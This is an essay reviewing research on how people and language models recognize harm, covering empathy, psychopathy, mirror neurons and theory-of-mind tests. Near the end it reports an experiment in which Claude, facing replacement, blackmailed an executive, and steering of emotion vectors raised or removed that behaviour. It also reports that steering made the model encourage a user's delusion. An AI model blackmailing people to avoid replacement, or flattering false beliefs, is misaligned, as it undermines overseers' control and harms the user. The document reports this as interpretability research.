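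This is the best evidence that people's own pain affects how they judge the pain of others, but it doesn't establish that they judge it by re-creating it. Someone who has just found the shocks mild has some reason to think the machine gives mild shocks, and may not fully allow for the painkiller she believes she has taken. That explanation is consistent with theory-theory. Placebos also reduce stress and anxiety, so observers might have been less troubled by everything, including other people's pain.

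Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect on judgements of other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues rubbed a fake anaesthetic gel on the right hands of 45 people, after publishing their predictions and methods. The gel worked well, with participants rating shocks to the right hand at 3.6 and shocks to the left at 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 8. But they rated the pain of right and left hands almost exactly the same in pictures of other people's injuries. A statistical comparison favoured no reduction for right hands over the predicted reduction by about eight to one.

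Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues (2021), in *Another's pain in my brain*, likewise found no evidence of an effect on the sensory side of empathy when the same 45 people saw another person receive shocks. People don't seem to judge an injury to someone's right hand by what they feel in their own. A general effect is still possible, because the 45 found the pictures less unpleasant than did 38 people who had rated them without any gel, though they did not think the injuries hurt less. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

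Another laboratory's placebo experiment, *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, had a similar outcome. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) also got a similar result in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, which tried to remove the influence of expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and an inert pill on another, and told them that both were meant to improve the brain scans. They expected naltrexone to make pain worse, but it made the participants' own pain milder and made watching another person's pain less unpleasant. The participants' ratings of how much the other person was hurting did not reliably change.

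| What the researchers did | Own pain | Judgement of the other person's pain | Unpleasantness of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a fake painkiller (2015) | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Put fake anaesthetic gel on one hand (2021) | Fell in that hand | No fall | Possibly fell, but not for one hand in particular |
| Induced placebo pain relief in another laboratory | Fell | No reliable fall | Fell slightly |
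| Gave naltrexone without saying what it was (2026) | Fell | No reliable fall | Fell |

The last two columns correspond roughly to recognizing harm and to affective empathy. Dulling people's own pain seems to make other people's pain less upsetting to watch, but only the 2015 experiments clearly found that it also made that pain seem milder. The later experiments could have missed a small effect. Braunstein and colleagues, from the laboratory that produced the 2015 result, say that its placebo findings have not yet been independently replicated, although another group has reported similar results with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol).

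The hypnosis experiment by Braboszcz and colleagues is consistent with this account. An anaesthetist hypnotized highly suggestible volunteers and told them that their right hand was going numb, as if it had been lying in snow. It then took an extra 1.3 °C of heat to hurt them. When the volunteers looked at photographs of scalpels cutting hands, their insula and amygdala responded less than usual, although rare pictures of harmless things still produced strong responses. Several said afterwards that the photographs had upset them less. But nobody asked them how much the cuts would hurt, so the experiment doesn't show whether they recognized the pain less well.

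### Losing an emotion and the ability to recognize it

Brain injuries provide another kind of evidence. If people recognize an emotion in others by using their own capacity for it, damage that removes this capacity should also make the emotion hard to recognize in others. In 2005 Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases that appear to fit this prediction.

In 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues described N.K., a man with damage to the left insula and nearby regions. He had trouble recognizing disgust in faces and voices, though not most other emotions, and he reported feeling less disgust than other people. Another patient, a woman known as S.M., had a rare disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported in 1994 that she could not recognize fear in faces. She also showed no fear when other researchers later took her to a haunted house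 and when they handed her a snake.

Goldman's account of low-level mindreading predicts such pairs of losses. A theory-theorist can reply that neighbouring parts of the brain may handle feeling disgust and knowing about it, so one injury could damage both. That reply is weaker when the patient still knows what disgusts people, as many people with Huntington's disease do.

However, S.M.'s case had another explanation. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues found that she hardly looked at people's eyes, where fear shows most. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear as well as anyone else. Once they stopped reminding her, she went back to hardly looking at them and made the same mistakes again. Her own capacity for fear had not returned, so she evidently did not need it to recognize fear in a face. The amygdala probably helps by directing attention to the eyes, which a machine could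 learn to do without being afraid.

Disgust remains the better case for simulation theory, but the evidence comes from a handful of people with damage to several brain regions. Mistaking a disgusted face for an angry one is also quite different from failing to see that a person has been harmed.

### The broken mirror theory

Mirror neurons also seemed to explain autism. In 2005 Lindsay Oberman and colleagues recorded brain waves from ten autistic people and ten others. A rhythm over the brain's movement regions normally weakens both when people move a hand and when they watch someone else do so. In the autistic group it weakened only when they moved their own hands. The next year, Mirella Dapretto and colleagues reported that autistic children had less activity than other children in a supposed mirror region while imitating facial expressions. The idea that autistic people have "broken mirrors"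 became popular around this time.

The theory that the mirror system works differently in autism has not held up well. Dinstein and colleagues scanned autistic adults in 2010 and found normal brain responses to their own and other people's hand movements. Antonia Hamilton reviewed 25 studies in 2013 and found little evidence that the mirror system as a whole works differently in autistic people. The brain-wave measure also proved unreliable, because a nearby rhythm that depends on attention is easily mistaken for the one being measured. If the theory were true, we might also expect autistic people to have trouble noticing that a victim is in pain, but they judged the suffering of the man in the wordless cartoons much as others did.

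### What mirroring adds to recognition

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok, who published *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* in 2014, points out that people understand many actions they can't perform. People who can barely speak after a stroke can often still understand speech. People with Möbius syndrome, who are born with paralysed faces, cannot copy a grimace, yet in 2010 Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto found that 37 of them recognized facial expressions as well as other people did. Together with the results from people who have never felt pain, these findings are strong evidence that observers can recognize much harm without mirroring it. Riečanský and Lamm, whose laboratory ran the 2015 placebo experiments, also accept that a person may understand pain without ever having felt it.

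Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur took a more moderate view in their 2022 review of mirror neuron research. They concluded that mirror neurons help people copy movements and tell similar movements apart, such as different kinds of grip, but found no good evidence that they help people work out intentions. They also think people acquire mirror neurons through ordinary learning. For example, a baby who watches her own hand grasp things learns to associate the sight with the movement. In an earlier experiment that supports this view, Catmur and colleagues trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated the muscles of their little finger. If mirroring is just a learned association, it may often be a result of recognizing what someone is doing, and its presence in a brain (or in an artificial network, some of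 which have mirror-like units) is not a sign of special insight into minds.

Keysers and Gazzola continue to defend a larger role for mirroring, and their laboratory has produced the best evidence that it helps with recognizing harm. In experiments that Selene Gallo and colleagues published in 2018, participants watched films of a woman receiving a blow on the hand and could give up money to make the next blow lighter. They usually gave more when she seemed to be in more pain. When the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the hand area of the participants' somatosensory cortex, donations followed her pain less closely, but only if the films showed her hand rather than her face. In a further experiment, a weak electric current through the same area affected how well people judged her pain.

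People born unable to feel pain had a similar difficulty with the films that hid the victims' faces. In both cases, the observer's own body seems to help them estimate how much an injury hurts when they can't see the victim's expression. But the parallel isn't perfect, because Riečanský and Lamm report that the patients' somatosensory cortex responds normally to pictures of injuries. That activity may help only someone who has learned from experience what it goes with.

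Mirroring therefore probably helps observers recognize some physical harms, but only modestly. It can't help with a harm that the victim doesn't feel. For example, the woman whose diary was secretly read feels no distress about it, so mirroring her feelings wouldn't reveal the harm.

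## Psychopathy: recognizing harm without being moved by it

An observer can recognize that someone is in pain, by mirroring or otherwise, and still not care. The usual example is psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, little empathy or remorse, manipulation, impulsiveness and, often, crime. If people with psychopathy recognize harm as well as other people do, then recognizing harm doesn't require being moved by it.

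Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. After a long interview and usually a review of the person's records, an assessor gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as lack of remorse or poor control of behaviour. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. According to *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), most people score 4 or 5, while 15–25% of prisoners have high levels of psychopathic traits. Some items concern callousness and superficial charm, and others concern an unstable, antisocial way of life, so two people can reach 30 with rather different personalities.

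### How a victim's distress might restrain an aggressor

James Blair, who had tested whether autistic children distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones, also proposed an explanation for why most people are reluctant to hurt others. He noted that some animals, such as dogs, tend to stop attacking when their opponent signals submission, and suggested that people have a similar mechanism, triggered by sad and frightened expressions. *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) describes how this mechanism would shape a child's behaviour, roughly as follows.

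1. A child hits another child, who cries.
2. The crying triggers a threat response in the first child. Her body becomes aroused, her attention shifts and she usually freezes.
3. She finds this unpleasant, and comes to associate the feeling with hitting.
4. Eventually the mere thought of hitting someone is unpleasant.

In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, Blair compares a victim's distress to a punishment. He thinks that distress has little effect on people with psychopathy, so they don't learn to find the thought of hurting others unpleasant.

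The child in this account doesn't need to work out what her victim believes, which would explain why autistic children can recognize moral wrongs even when they fail false-belief tasks. The account also fits well with an experiment in which the psychologist Judith Smetana described misdeeds to children using a made-up word. They treated "dool" as a moral wrong when they heard that "X has done dool and made Y cry", and as a broken rule when they heard that the teacher had told X off for it.

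The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that natural disasters also cause distress, yet nobody thinks an earthquake is morally wrong. This is a good objection to the account as a theory of moral judgement, but it matters less for harm recognition, since earthquakes do harm people. A bigger problem is that the mechanism depends on visible distress, so, like mirroring, it can't detect the harm in secretly reading someone's diary. Blair and colleagues accept that many kinds of moral reasoning also require theory of mind.

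### Telling right from wrong

Blair's account predicts that people with psychopathy will have trouble telling moral wrongs from conventional ones. In 1995 he tested ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in high-security hospitals in England. The psychopathic group did fail to draw the distinction, but the philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that they tended to say none of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed them. This was unexpected, because if victims' suffering meant nothing to them, they should have treated hitting someone like talking in class, as something a teacher could allow.

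Blair suspected that the psychopathic offenders were hoping for release and wanted to show they had learned society's rules. He also found that they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when explaining why an act was wrong, which fits his account better.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) made it harder for prisoners to give answers meant to impress the researchers. They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so nobody could do well by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, although scores on some parts of the checklist did. The study was more than five times the size of Blair's 1995 study and avoided its main weakness, so Blair's result is now poor evidence that people with psychopathy can't tell which acts have victims.

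Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, used harder cases, giving 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In one dilemma of this type, you must decide whether to kill a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone in a bunker, including the baby. During a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, which suggests that their emotional responses were weak. Yet the three groups' answers to the dilemmas did not reliably differ (F = 0.21, p = 0.81). All three were less willing to harm someone by direct physical contact, such as pushing him off a bridge, than by impersonal means, such as flipping a switch.

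The paper's title goes further than this evidence. With only 14 people in the psychopathic group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.9 standard deviations. In four of the 11 dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, the psychopathic group approved of the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?" rather than "Would it be wrong?" Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do in such dilemmas but not what they judged acceptable.

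*Rational, emotional, or both?* describes a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) that found a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. But moral dilemmas are a poor test of harm recognition because they state who will die. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) makes the related criticism that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and may miss a difference in how people judge causing distress.

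Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders stories like the one about Steve and the falling box. The psychopathic group judged accidental harm more permissible than the other offenders did. In Moran's study, by contrast, autistic adults judged it less permissible than non-autistic adults did.

Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose a model that would explain this. Suppose Mr Blue is on a swing and hits Mr Red, whom he hasn't seen. Mr Red's suffering upsets an observer and makes her think badly of Mr Blue. When she realizes it was an accident, she has to suppress this reaction. An observer who hardly reacts to Mr Red's suffering has little to suppress, so she excuses Mr Blue more easily. On this explanation, the psychopathic offenders knew from the stories that the victims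 were hurt but were less moved by it.

### Recognizing fear and pain in faces

Facial expressions provide a more direct test because participants have to recognize the distress for themselves. Researchers usually show them photographs and ask what emotion the person in each one is feeling. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* combined 13 such studies and found that adults with high levels of psychopathy did slightly worse than those with low levels, by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with more psychopathic traits would do worse about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if psychopathy made no difference.

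Earlier meta-analyses also found deficits in recognizing emotions. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths* (Wilson, Juodis and Porter, 2011) combined 22 studies with 1,387 participants in total. The deficits for some emotions were larger when participants had to answer in words, so some participants may have had more trouble naming an emotion than seeing it. *Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012) combined 26 studies with 1,376 participants and found deficits for several emotions, in voices as well as faces. On Blair's account, the trouble should be mainly with fear and sadness, so a general deficit suggests that something else, such as inattention, is involved.

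Results vary widely between studies. In one, offenders with high psychopathy scores identified 50% of expressions correctly, compared with 71% for those with low scores. In another, a group of 50 prisoners with high scores did as well as a group of 61 with low scores. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* (2025) reviewed 33 studies and found that only 13 reported lower accuracy in people with more psychopathic traits.

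Some of the deficit may not be specific to psychopathy. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* describes a meta-analysis by Abigail Marsh and Blair in which antisocial people were worse than others at recognizing fear and sadness, but psychopathic people did no worse than other antisocial people.

Pain matters more than happiness or surprise for recognizing harm, but researchers have studied it less. Dawel and colleagues and the 2025 meta-analysis each covered six emotions, and neither included pain. *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* (2022) cites a few studies in which people with psychopathic traits were also worse at recognizing pain in faces.

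People with psychopathy may sometimes reach the same answers as other people about what someone feels, but in a different way. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* reports brain scans of 11 imprisoned psychopaths and 18 other people as they identified emotions and worked out what others were feeling. The psychopaths did about as well as the others overall, but their amygdala and several other regions were less active during the second task. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference in accuracy.

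### Empathy on request

In 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested whether people with psychopathy can't respond to other people's pain or just don't do so by default. They scanned the brains of 18 people with psychopathy and a control group. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* describes the films they used as showing one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Participants first watched the films as they would watch a favourite film, then watched again while trying to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched participants' own hands in the same ways to find out which brain regions responded to the real experience.

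When participants simply watched, the psychopathic group had less activity than the controls in the brain regions that responded to the real experience. When they tried to empathize, most of this difference disappeared. Keysers told BBC News that such people "have a switch to turn it on and off", and that the switch seems to be off by default (The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*).

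The study suggests that people with psychopathy have some ability to respond to others' pain but little inclination to use it. However, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests entirely on brain activity. An instruction to empathize also makes people pay attention, and attention alone may activate regions such as the insula. The scans can't show whether the offenders became better at judging what the people in the films felt.

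Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, suggest another possibility, that Meffert's participants thought harder about the other person's pain without feeling anything themselves. In their own study, 67 people on probation or parole looked at upsetting pictures and on some trials were told to increase whatever emotion they felt. The 15 with high psychopathy scores had weaker brain responses than the rest when they just looked, but not when they tried to increase their emotion. Mental effort alone probably doesn't explain this, because trying to reduce an emotion also takes effort, yet it produced less activity in the left insula and amygdala. But the pictures included snakes and spiders as well as people in distress, so the result concerns emotion in general more than empathy.

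A larger study found that instructions don't always help. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, showed 121 prisoners pictures of injuries such as a finger caught in a door. When the 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores imagined the injuries happening to themselves, their brains responded in the typical way. When they imagined someone else being injured, the response was atypical, and men who scored higher on callous and manipulative traits had weaker responses in the insula and amygdala. Among the 37, these traits were also correlated with the response of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Decety and colleagues had previously found stronger responses there in aggressive adolescents, but this activity does not prove that anyone enjoyed the pictures.

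Even the default response is not always weak. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (2021) reports that violent films activated the insula and cingulate cortex more in psychopathic offenders than in other people. In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* (2022), psychopathic offenders' brains responded less than other people's to every expression tested except the sound of crying, a signal that should affect them less according to Blair's account.

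Recognition tests measure ability rather than inclination, because a researcher who asks what a face expresses has already directed the participant's attention to it. Someone might do well on such a test and still walk past a frightened person without noticing their fear. The small deficits in the meta-analyses may therefore underestimate how much harm people with psychopathy miss in everyday life.

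### How separate recognition and concern are

Evidence from psychopathy supports the claim that recognizing distress and caring about it are partly separate, though people often cite it as proof that they are fully separate. Many people with psychopathy recognize distress about as well as others do but care about it much less. On average, though, they are slightly worse at recognizing it, and this may be partly because they care less.

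Concern gives people a reason to look at others' faces and wonder what is wrong. Someone who has cared little about others since childhood will have done this less, and may have learned less about what hurts them. Two findings give this idea some support. Among people born unable to feel pain, those with more empathy inferred more pain from faces and filmed accidents. In a 2006 experiment by Mark Dadds and colleagues, boys with strong psychopathic traits were poor at recognizing fear in faces, but improved when told to look at the eyes. The same instruction helped the patient S.M.

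Other evidence suggests that the effect is small, at least for faces. In one study described in the 2025 meta-analysis, people with high levels of psychopathy spent less time looking at emotional faces but identified the emotions just as accurately. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) reports that affective empathy is only weakly or inconsistently linked to accuracy in recognizing expressions. However, posed photographs are fairly easy to interpret. A man who has never cared whether he humiliates people might recognize a frightened face at once but fail to see that a gift is humiliating, and the usual tests would not detect this.

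The influence could also run the other way. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* (2024) suggests that children who fail to recognize distress may not develop concern for others. In one experiment, young offenders who had practised recognizing anger, sadness and fear later committed less serious offences. But they weren't selected for psychopathy, and better recognition may have helped them avoid fights without making them care more. Comparing groups of adults can't settle which comes first. Researchers would need to follow children for years, measuring both recognition and concern.

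Even if concern for people improves recognition, someone can also pay close attention to people in order to exploit them. In 2013 Angela Book and colleagues showed prisoners short films of people walking, some of whom had been victims of violence or bullying. Prisoners with more of the callous and manipulative traits were better at judging which people were vulnerable. The study was small, and seeing that someone is vulnerable is not quite the same as seeing that something harms her. But a person who habitually manipulates others needs to know what they fear and what they would most hate to lose.

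An indifferent observer is therefore likely to recognize harms most accurately when they affect his own plans. A con man may see at once that a widow would be ruined if she lost her savings, but never notice that his jokes humiliate his assistant. Understanding the widow makes him more dangerous to her, and the same could be true of an AI that understood people without caring about them.

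## What language models can infer about beliefs and feelings

A language model has only what people have written to infer beliefs and feelings from, without the human body and childhood that even a con man who feels nothing for his victims can draw on.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain why this teaches it something about minds. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks the customer's frustration will predict his words better. Developers then use ratings from people or from another AI to train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. This assistant is rather like a character in a novel, and where the developers haven't specified its behavior, the model falls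 back on what it learned about people in the first stage.

A language model is in much the same position as people born unable to feel pain, who learned from others what hurts, except that the model has had to learn about every feeling this way. It also usually has less evidence. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, points out that people infer what others think and feel partly from faces and tone of voice, which written messages leave out.

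### Early tests

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief tasks like the one about Maxi and his chocolate. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, then showed that such a score might mean little. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, still answered that the person would believe it contained chocolate, perhaps because it recognized the type of story but missed the changed detail.

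In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but did badly on faux pas stories, such as one in which a guest insults curtains that the host made. Asked whether the guest knew that the host had made them, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't specify. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the guest knew or didn't know, it was almost always right. It had apparently inferred what the guest knew without giving it as an answer when first asked, so a test score can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

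Melanie Sclar and colleagues later automated the search for stories that models get wrong. On the stories their program selected, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B, according to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). Because the program selected hard stories, these figures show that failures were easy to find but don't estimate accuracy on ordinary stories. Adults also get some altered versions wrong, so it is unclear how much more fragile the models are than people.

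### Acting on what someone believes

Protecting someone from harm often takes more than knowing what she believes. Suppose a sealed tin of crisps in a supermarket is full of mould, and Mary carries it to the till. SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues first released in 2024, includes three questions about stories like this. Does Mary know about the mould? Will she pay for the tin or report it? If she pays, was that reasonable?

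*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) gives the original results, in which leading models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, but fewer than 50% of the second and fewer than 25% of the third. On the third, the models often failed to excuse Mary for what she didn't know, which concerns blame more than harm. The low score on the second is more worrying, because a system that predicts that Mary will report mould she doesn't know about won't identify a need to warn her.

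*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act on their own, illustrates the same gap with rock-paper-scissors. According to the overview, a language model may perfectly predict that its opponent will play rock and then play scissors, which loses, whereas a person who notices that her opponent always plays rock will predict rock and play paper.

That description fit many models, but some newer ones do much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer opponents. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employee has to anticipate an employer who is also adapting to them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, averaged 26.6 points a round, not reliably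 different from the human average of about 27. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, and two other models also did worse than people.

GPT-4.1 had shirked in about 95% of rounds. When Sohail and colleagues told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 27.8. The same instruction helped the other two models, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, did worse than chance. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models had been able to read the employer all along. Some of it probably came just from varying their choices more.

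The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names. The opponents ranged from a simple program to one that reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored above the human average against every opponent. It did best against the most sophisticated one, while people did slightly worse as opponents became more sophisticated.

GPT-5 can therefore act on its predictions, at least in a game with clear rules and a score after every round. But its opponents were programs, which have no feelings, and a player can exploit their habits without understanding much about people.

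In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep track of what a partner doesn't know, which is closer to everyday mindreading. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a gardener and the other a cook, with the words "spade", "oven", "basil" and "car".

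| What the players know | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Basil | It suits both of them |
| The gardener knows her partner is a cook, but the cook knows only her own profession | Oven | The cook has no reason to choose a gardening word |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Car | It is the one word that favours no profession |

In each case, both players also know who knows what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models tested, made the best choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the others made the best choice only about 20–30% of the time in the second. In the third, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was told to think about its partner's identity and knowledge.

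When models failed in the third situation, at least one player had usually chosen a word from its own profession, as if its partner knew what it knew. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people.

Gemini's success may not carry over to human partners. Its partner was another copy of itself, so it could have succeeded by assuming the partner would make the same choice it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage in picking the intended word. Companies have since released newer models, so some of the failures may be out of date.

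### How a model keeps track of a false belief

Researchers can look inside a language model far more easily than inside a brain, because they can record all the model's internal activity, change any part of it, and rerun the model on the same story. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Zhu and others showed that researchers can tell from this activity whether a character's belief is true, and that altering the activity changes the model's answers.

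Sahin and colleagues wanted to know whether the parts of a model that do this are specialized for beliefs. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane, so Alice's belief about where it is becomes out of date. In another version, someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it, and the photograph becomes out of date, as in the photograph task that psychologists gave autistic children. A third version is a few lines of computer code that copy a list and then change the original, which leaves the copy out of date.

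The researchers studied attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They took the output of one head from a story in which Alice misses the move, inserted it into a story in which she sees it, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads to find which ones affected the answer.

One group of heads, in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, signalled whether Alice's belief still matched the world. A second group, in later layers, then looked up the old location or the new one. Much the same heads in the first group mattered for the photograph and the code, and the correlation between belief and code was 0.90. The signals were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers added the photograph signal to the belief stories, it shifted the answers slightly more than the belief signal did. The code signal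 had 75% of the belief signal's effect. The belief signal transferred less well to the other tasks, with 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph stories and 36% of the code signal's effect on code.

Qwen seems to handle false beliefs and out-of-date photographs with the same general method, which detects that a record no longer matches the world. This looks different from what happens in people, whose right temporoparietal junction responds considerably more to false beliefs than to such photographs. Many autistic children also passed the photograph task but failed the false-belief task.

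A second model, Gemma 2 27B, also had separate groups of heads for the two steps. However, Sahin and colleagues used only a few simple story templates and did not rule out that other parts of the model are specialized for beliefs. Mindreading also requires more than a method for handling out-of-date records. Such a method would help with Mary's tin of crisps, but not with working out why a gift humiliates someone.

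### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, looked for representations of emotions in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "afraid" or "humiliated", without using the word itself or a synonym. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

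$$v_e=\bar a_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar a_{e'}$$

Here *ā* is the average activity for one emotion, and *v* is the resulting pattern, which the researchers call an emotion vector. After removing some patterns that also appeared in neutral text, they could score any new passage by how closely the model's activity matched each vector. Krishnan and colleagues scored brain scans for pain in much the same way.

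The vectors are arranged roughly as people arrange emotions. Fear is close to anxiety, and joy is close to excitement. The main difference is between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and it correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second is between intense and calm emotions, and it correlates at 0.66 with people's ratings of intensity.

This arrangement may come mostly from vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the method with no language model, using only a fixed list of numbers for each word. Averaging these lists across all the words in a story was enough to tell which emotion the story was about, even when it never named that emotion. A story about a desperate man contains words like "arrest" and "jobless", which often appear near "desperate" in other texts. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected that a simple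 method might find a similar arrangement.

The result of another of their tests is harder to explain by vocabulary. A user writes that he feels great, has just taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain, and wants help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose.

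The man isn't terrified, so the vector can't be a copy of his feelings. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that such vectors may represent the situations that usually go with an emotion instead of the emotion itself, which fits the overdose well. Representing the situation may even make the harm easier to recognize, since an observer who shared the man's good mood would be less likely to notice the danger. It would help less with the humiliating gift, where the harm depends on how the recipient feels about the situation.

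The model also keeps some track of whose emotion is whose. In conversations, it used one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other participant's. Neither set was specific to the assistant or the user; each switched from one to the other when the speaker changed. The same happened in conversations between two invented people.

Changing the vectors' activity changed how the model behaved. In one scenario, Claude played a company's AI assistant that was about to be replaced, and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. In another test, a user was frightened because she believed her paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested that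 she was noticing coincidences and that she might talk to someone about her anxiety. Strengthening the "loving" vector made it warmly encourage the belief.

These results show that the vectors affect the model's behaviour, but not that it needs them to recognize emotions in others. A test similar to the placebo painkiller experiments would be to weaken the model's fear vector and see whether it then rates other people as less afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Reichman and others that used emotion representations to change which emotions models perceived. It remains unclear whether the model judges a user's emotions using the same representations that shape the assistant's own behaviour.

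The vectors also don't work much like human emotions. They mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can use earlier parts of the conversation when needed, so it may not have to maintain a mood. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotions reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's representations influence its output without doing this.

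### Asking a model to take someone's perspective

In 2023 Alex Wilf and colleagues borrowed an idea from simulation theory. Their method, SimToM, first has the model remove everything a character doesn't know from a story, and then has it answer the question using only what is left. This is a mechanical version of the step in which the student sets aside whatever Mr Tees doesn't share.

Filtering a story down to what a character knows helped the models of the time considerably, but *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) found that this filtering often goes wrong. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. GPT-3.5 correctly removed the move, but it also removed the sentence saying that the radish was in the crate, and then answered "bottle". In a sample of 50 questions, it wrongly removed something the character knew in 30% and wrongly kept something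 he didn't know in 18%.

Jeon and Lee instead leave the story intact and have the model state what the character does and doesn't know before it answers. They compared this with SimToM and with telling the model to think step by step. On the false-belief questions in a test called BigToM, the models answered the following percentages correctly.

| Model | Think step by step | Remove what the character doesn't know | State what the character doesn't know |
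|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.1 | 70.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.3 | 74.3 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.3 | 67.8 | 93.1 |

Removing the unknown events barely helped GPT-4o and made Gemma worse. Stating what the character didn't know helped every model.

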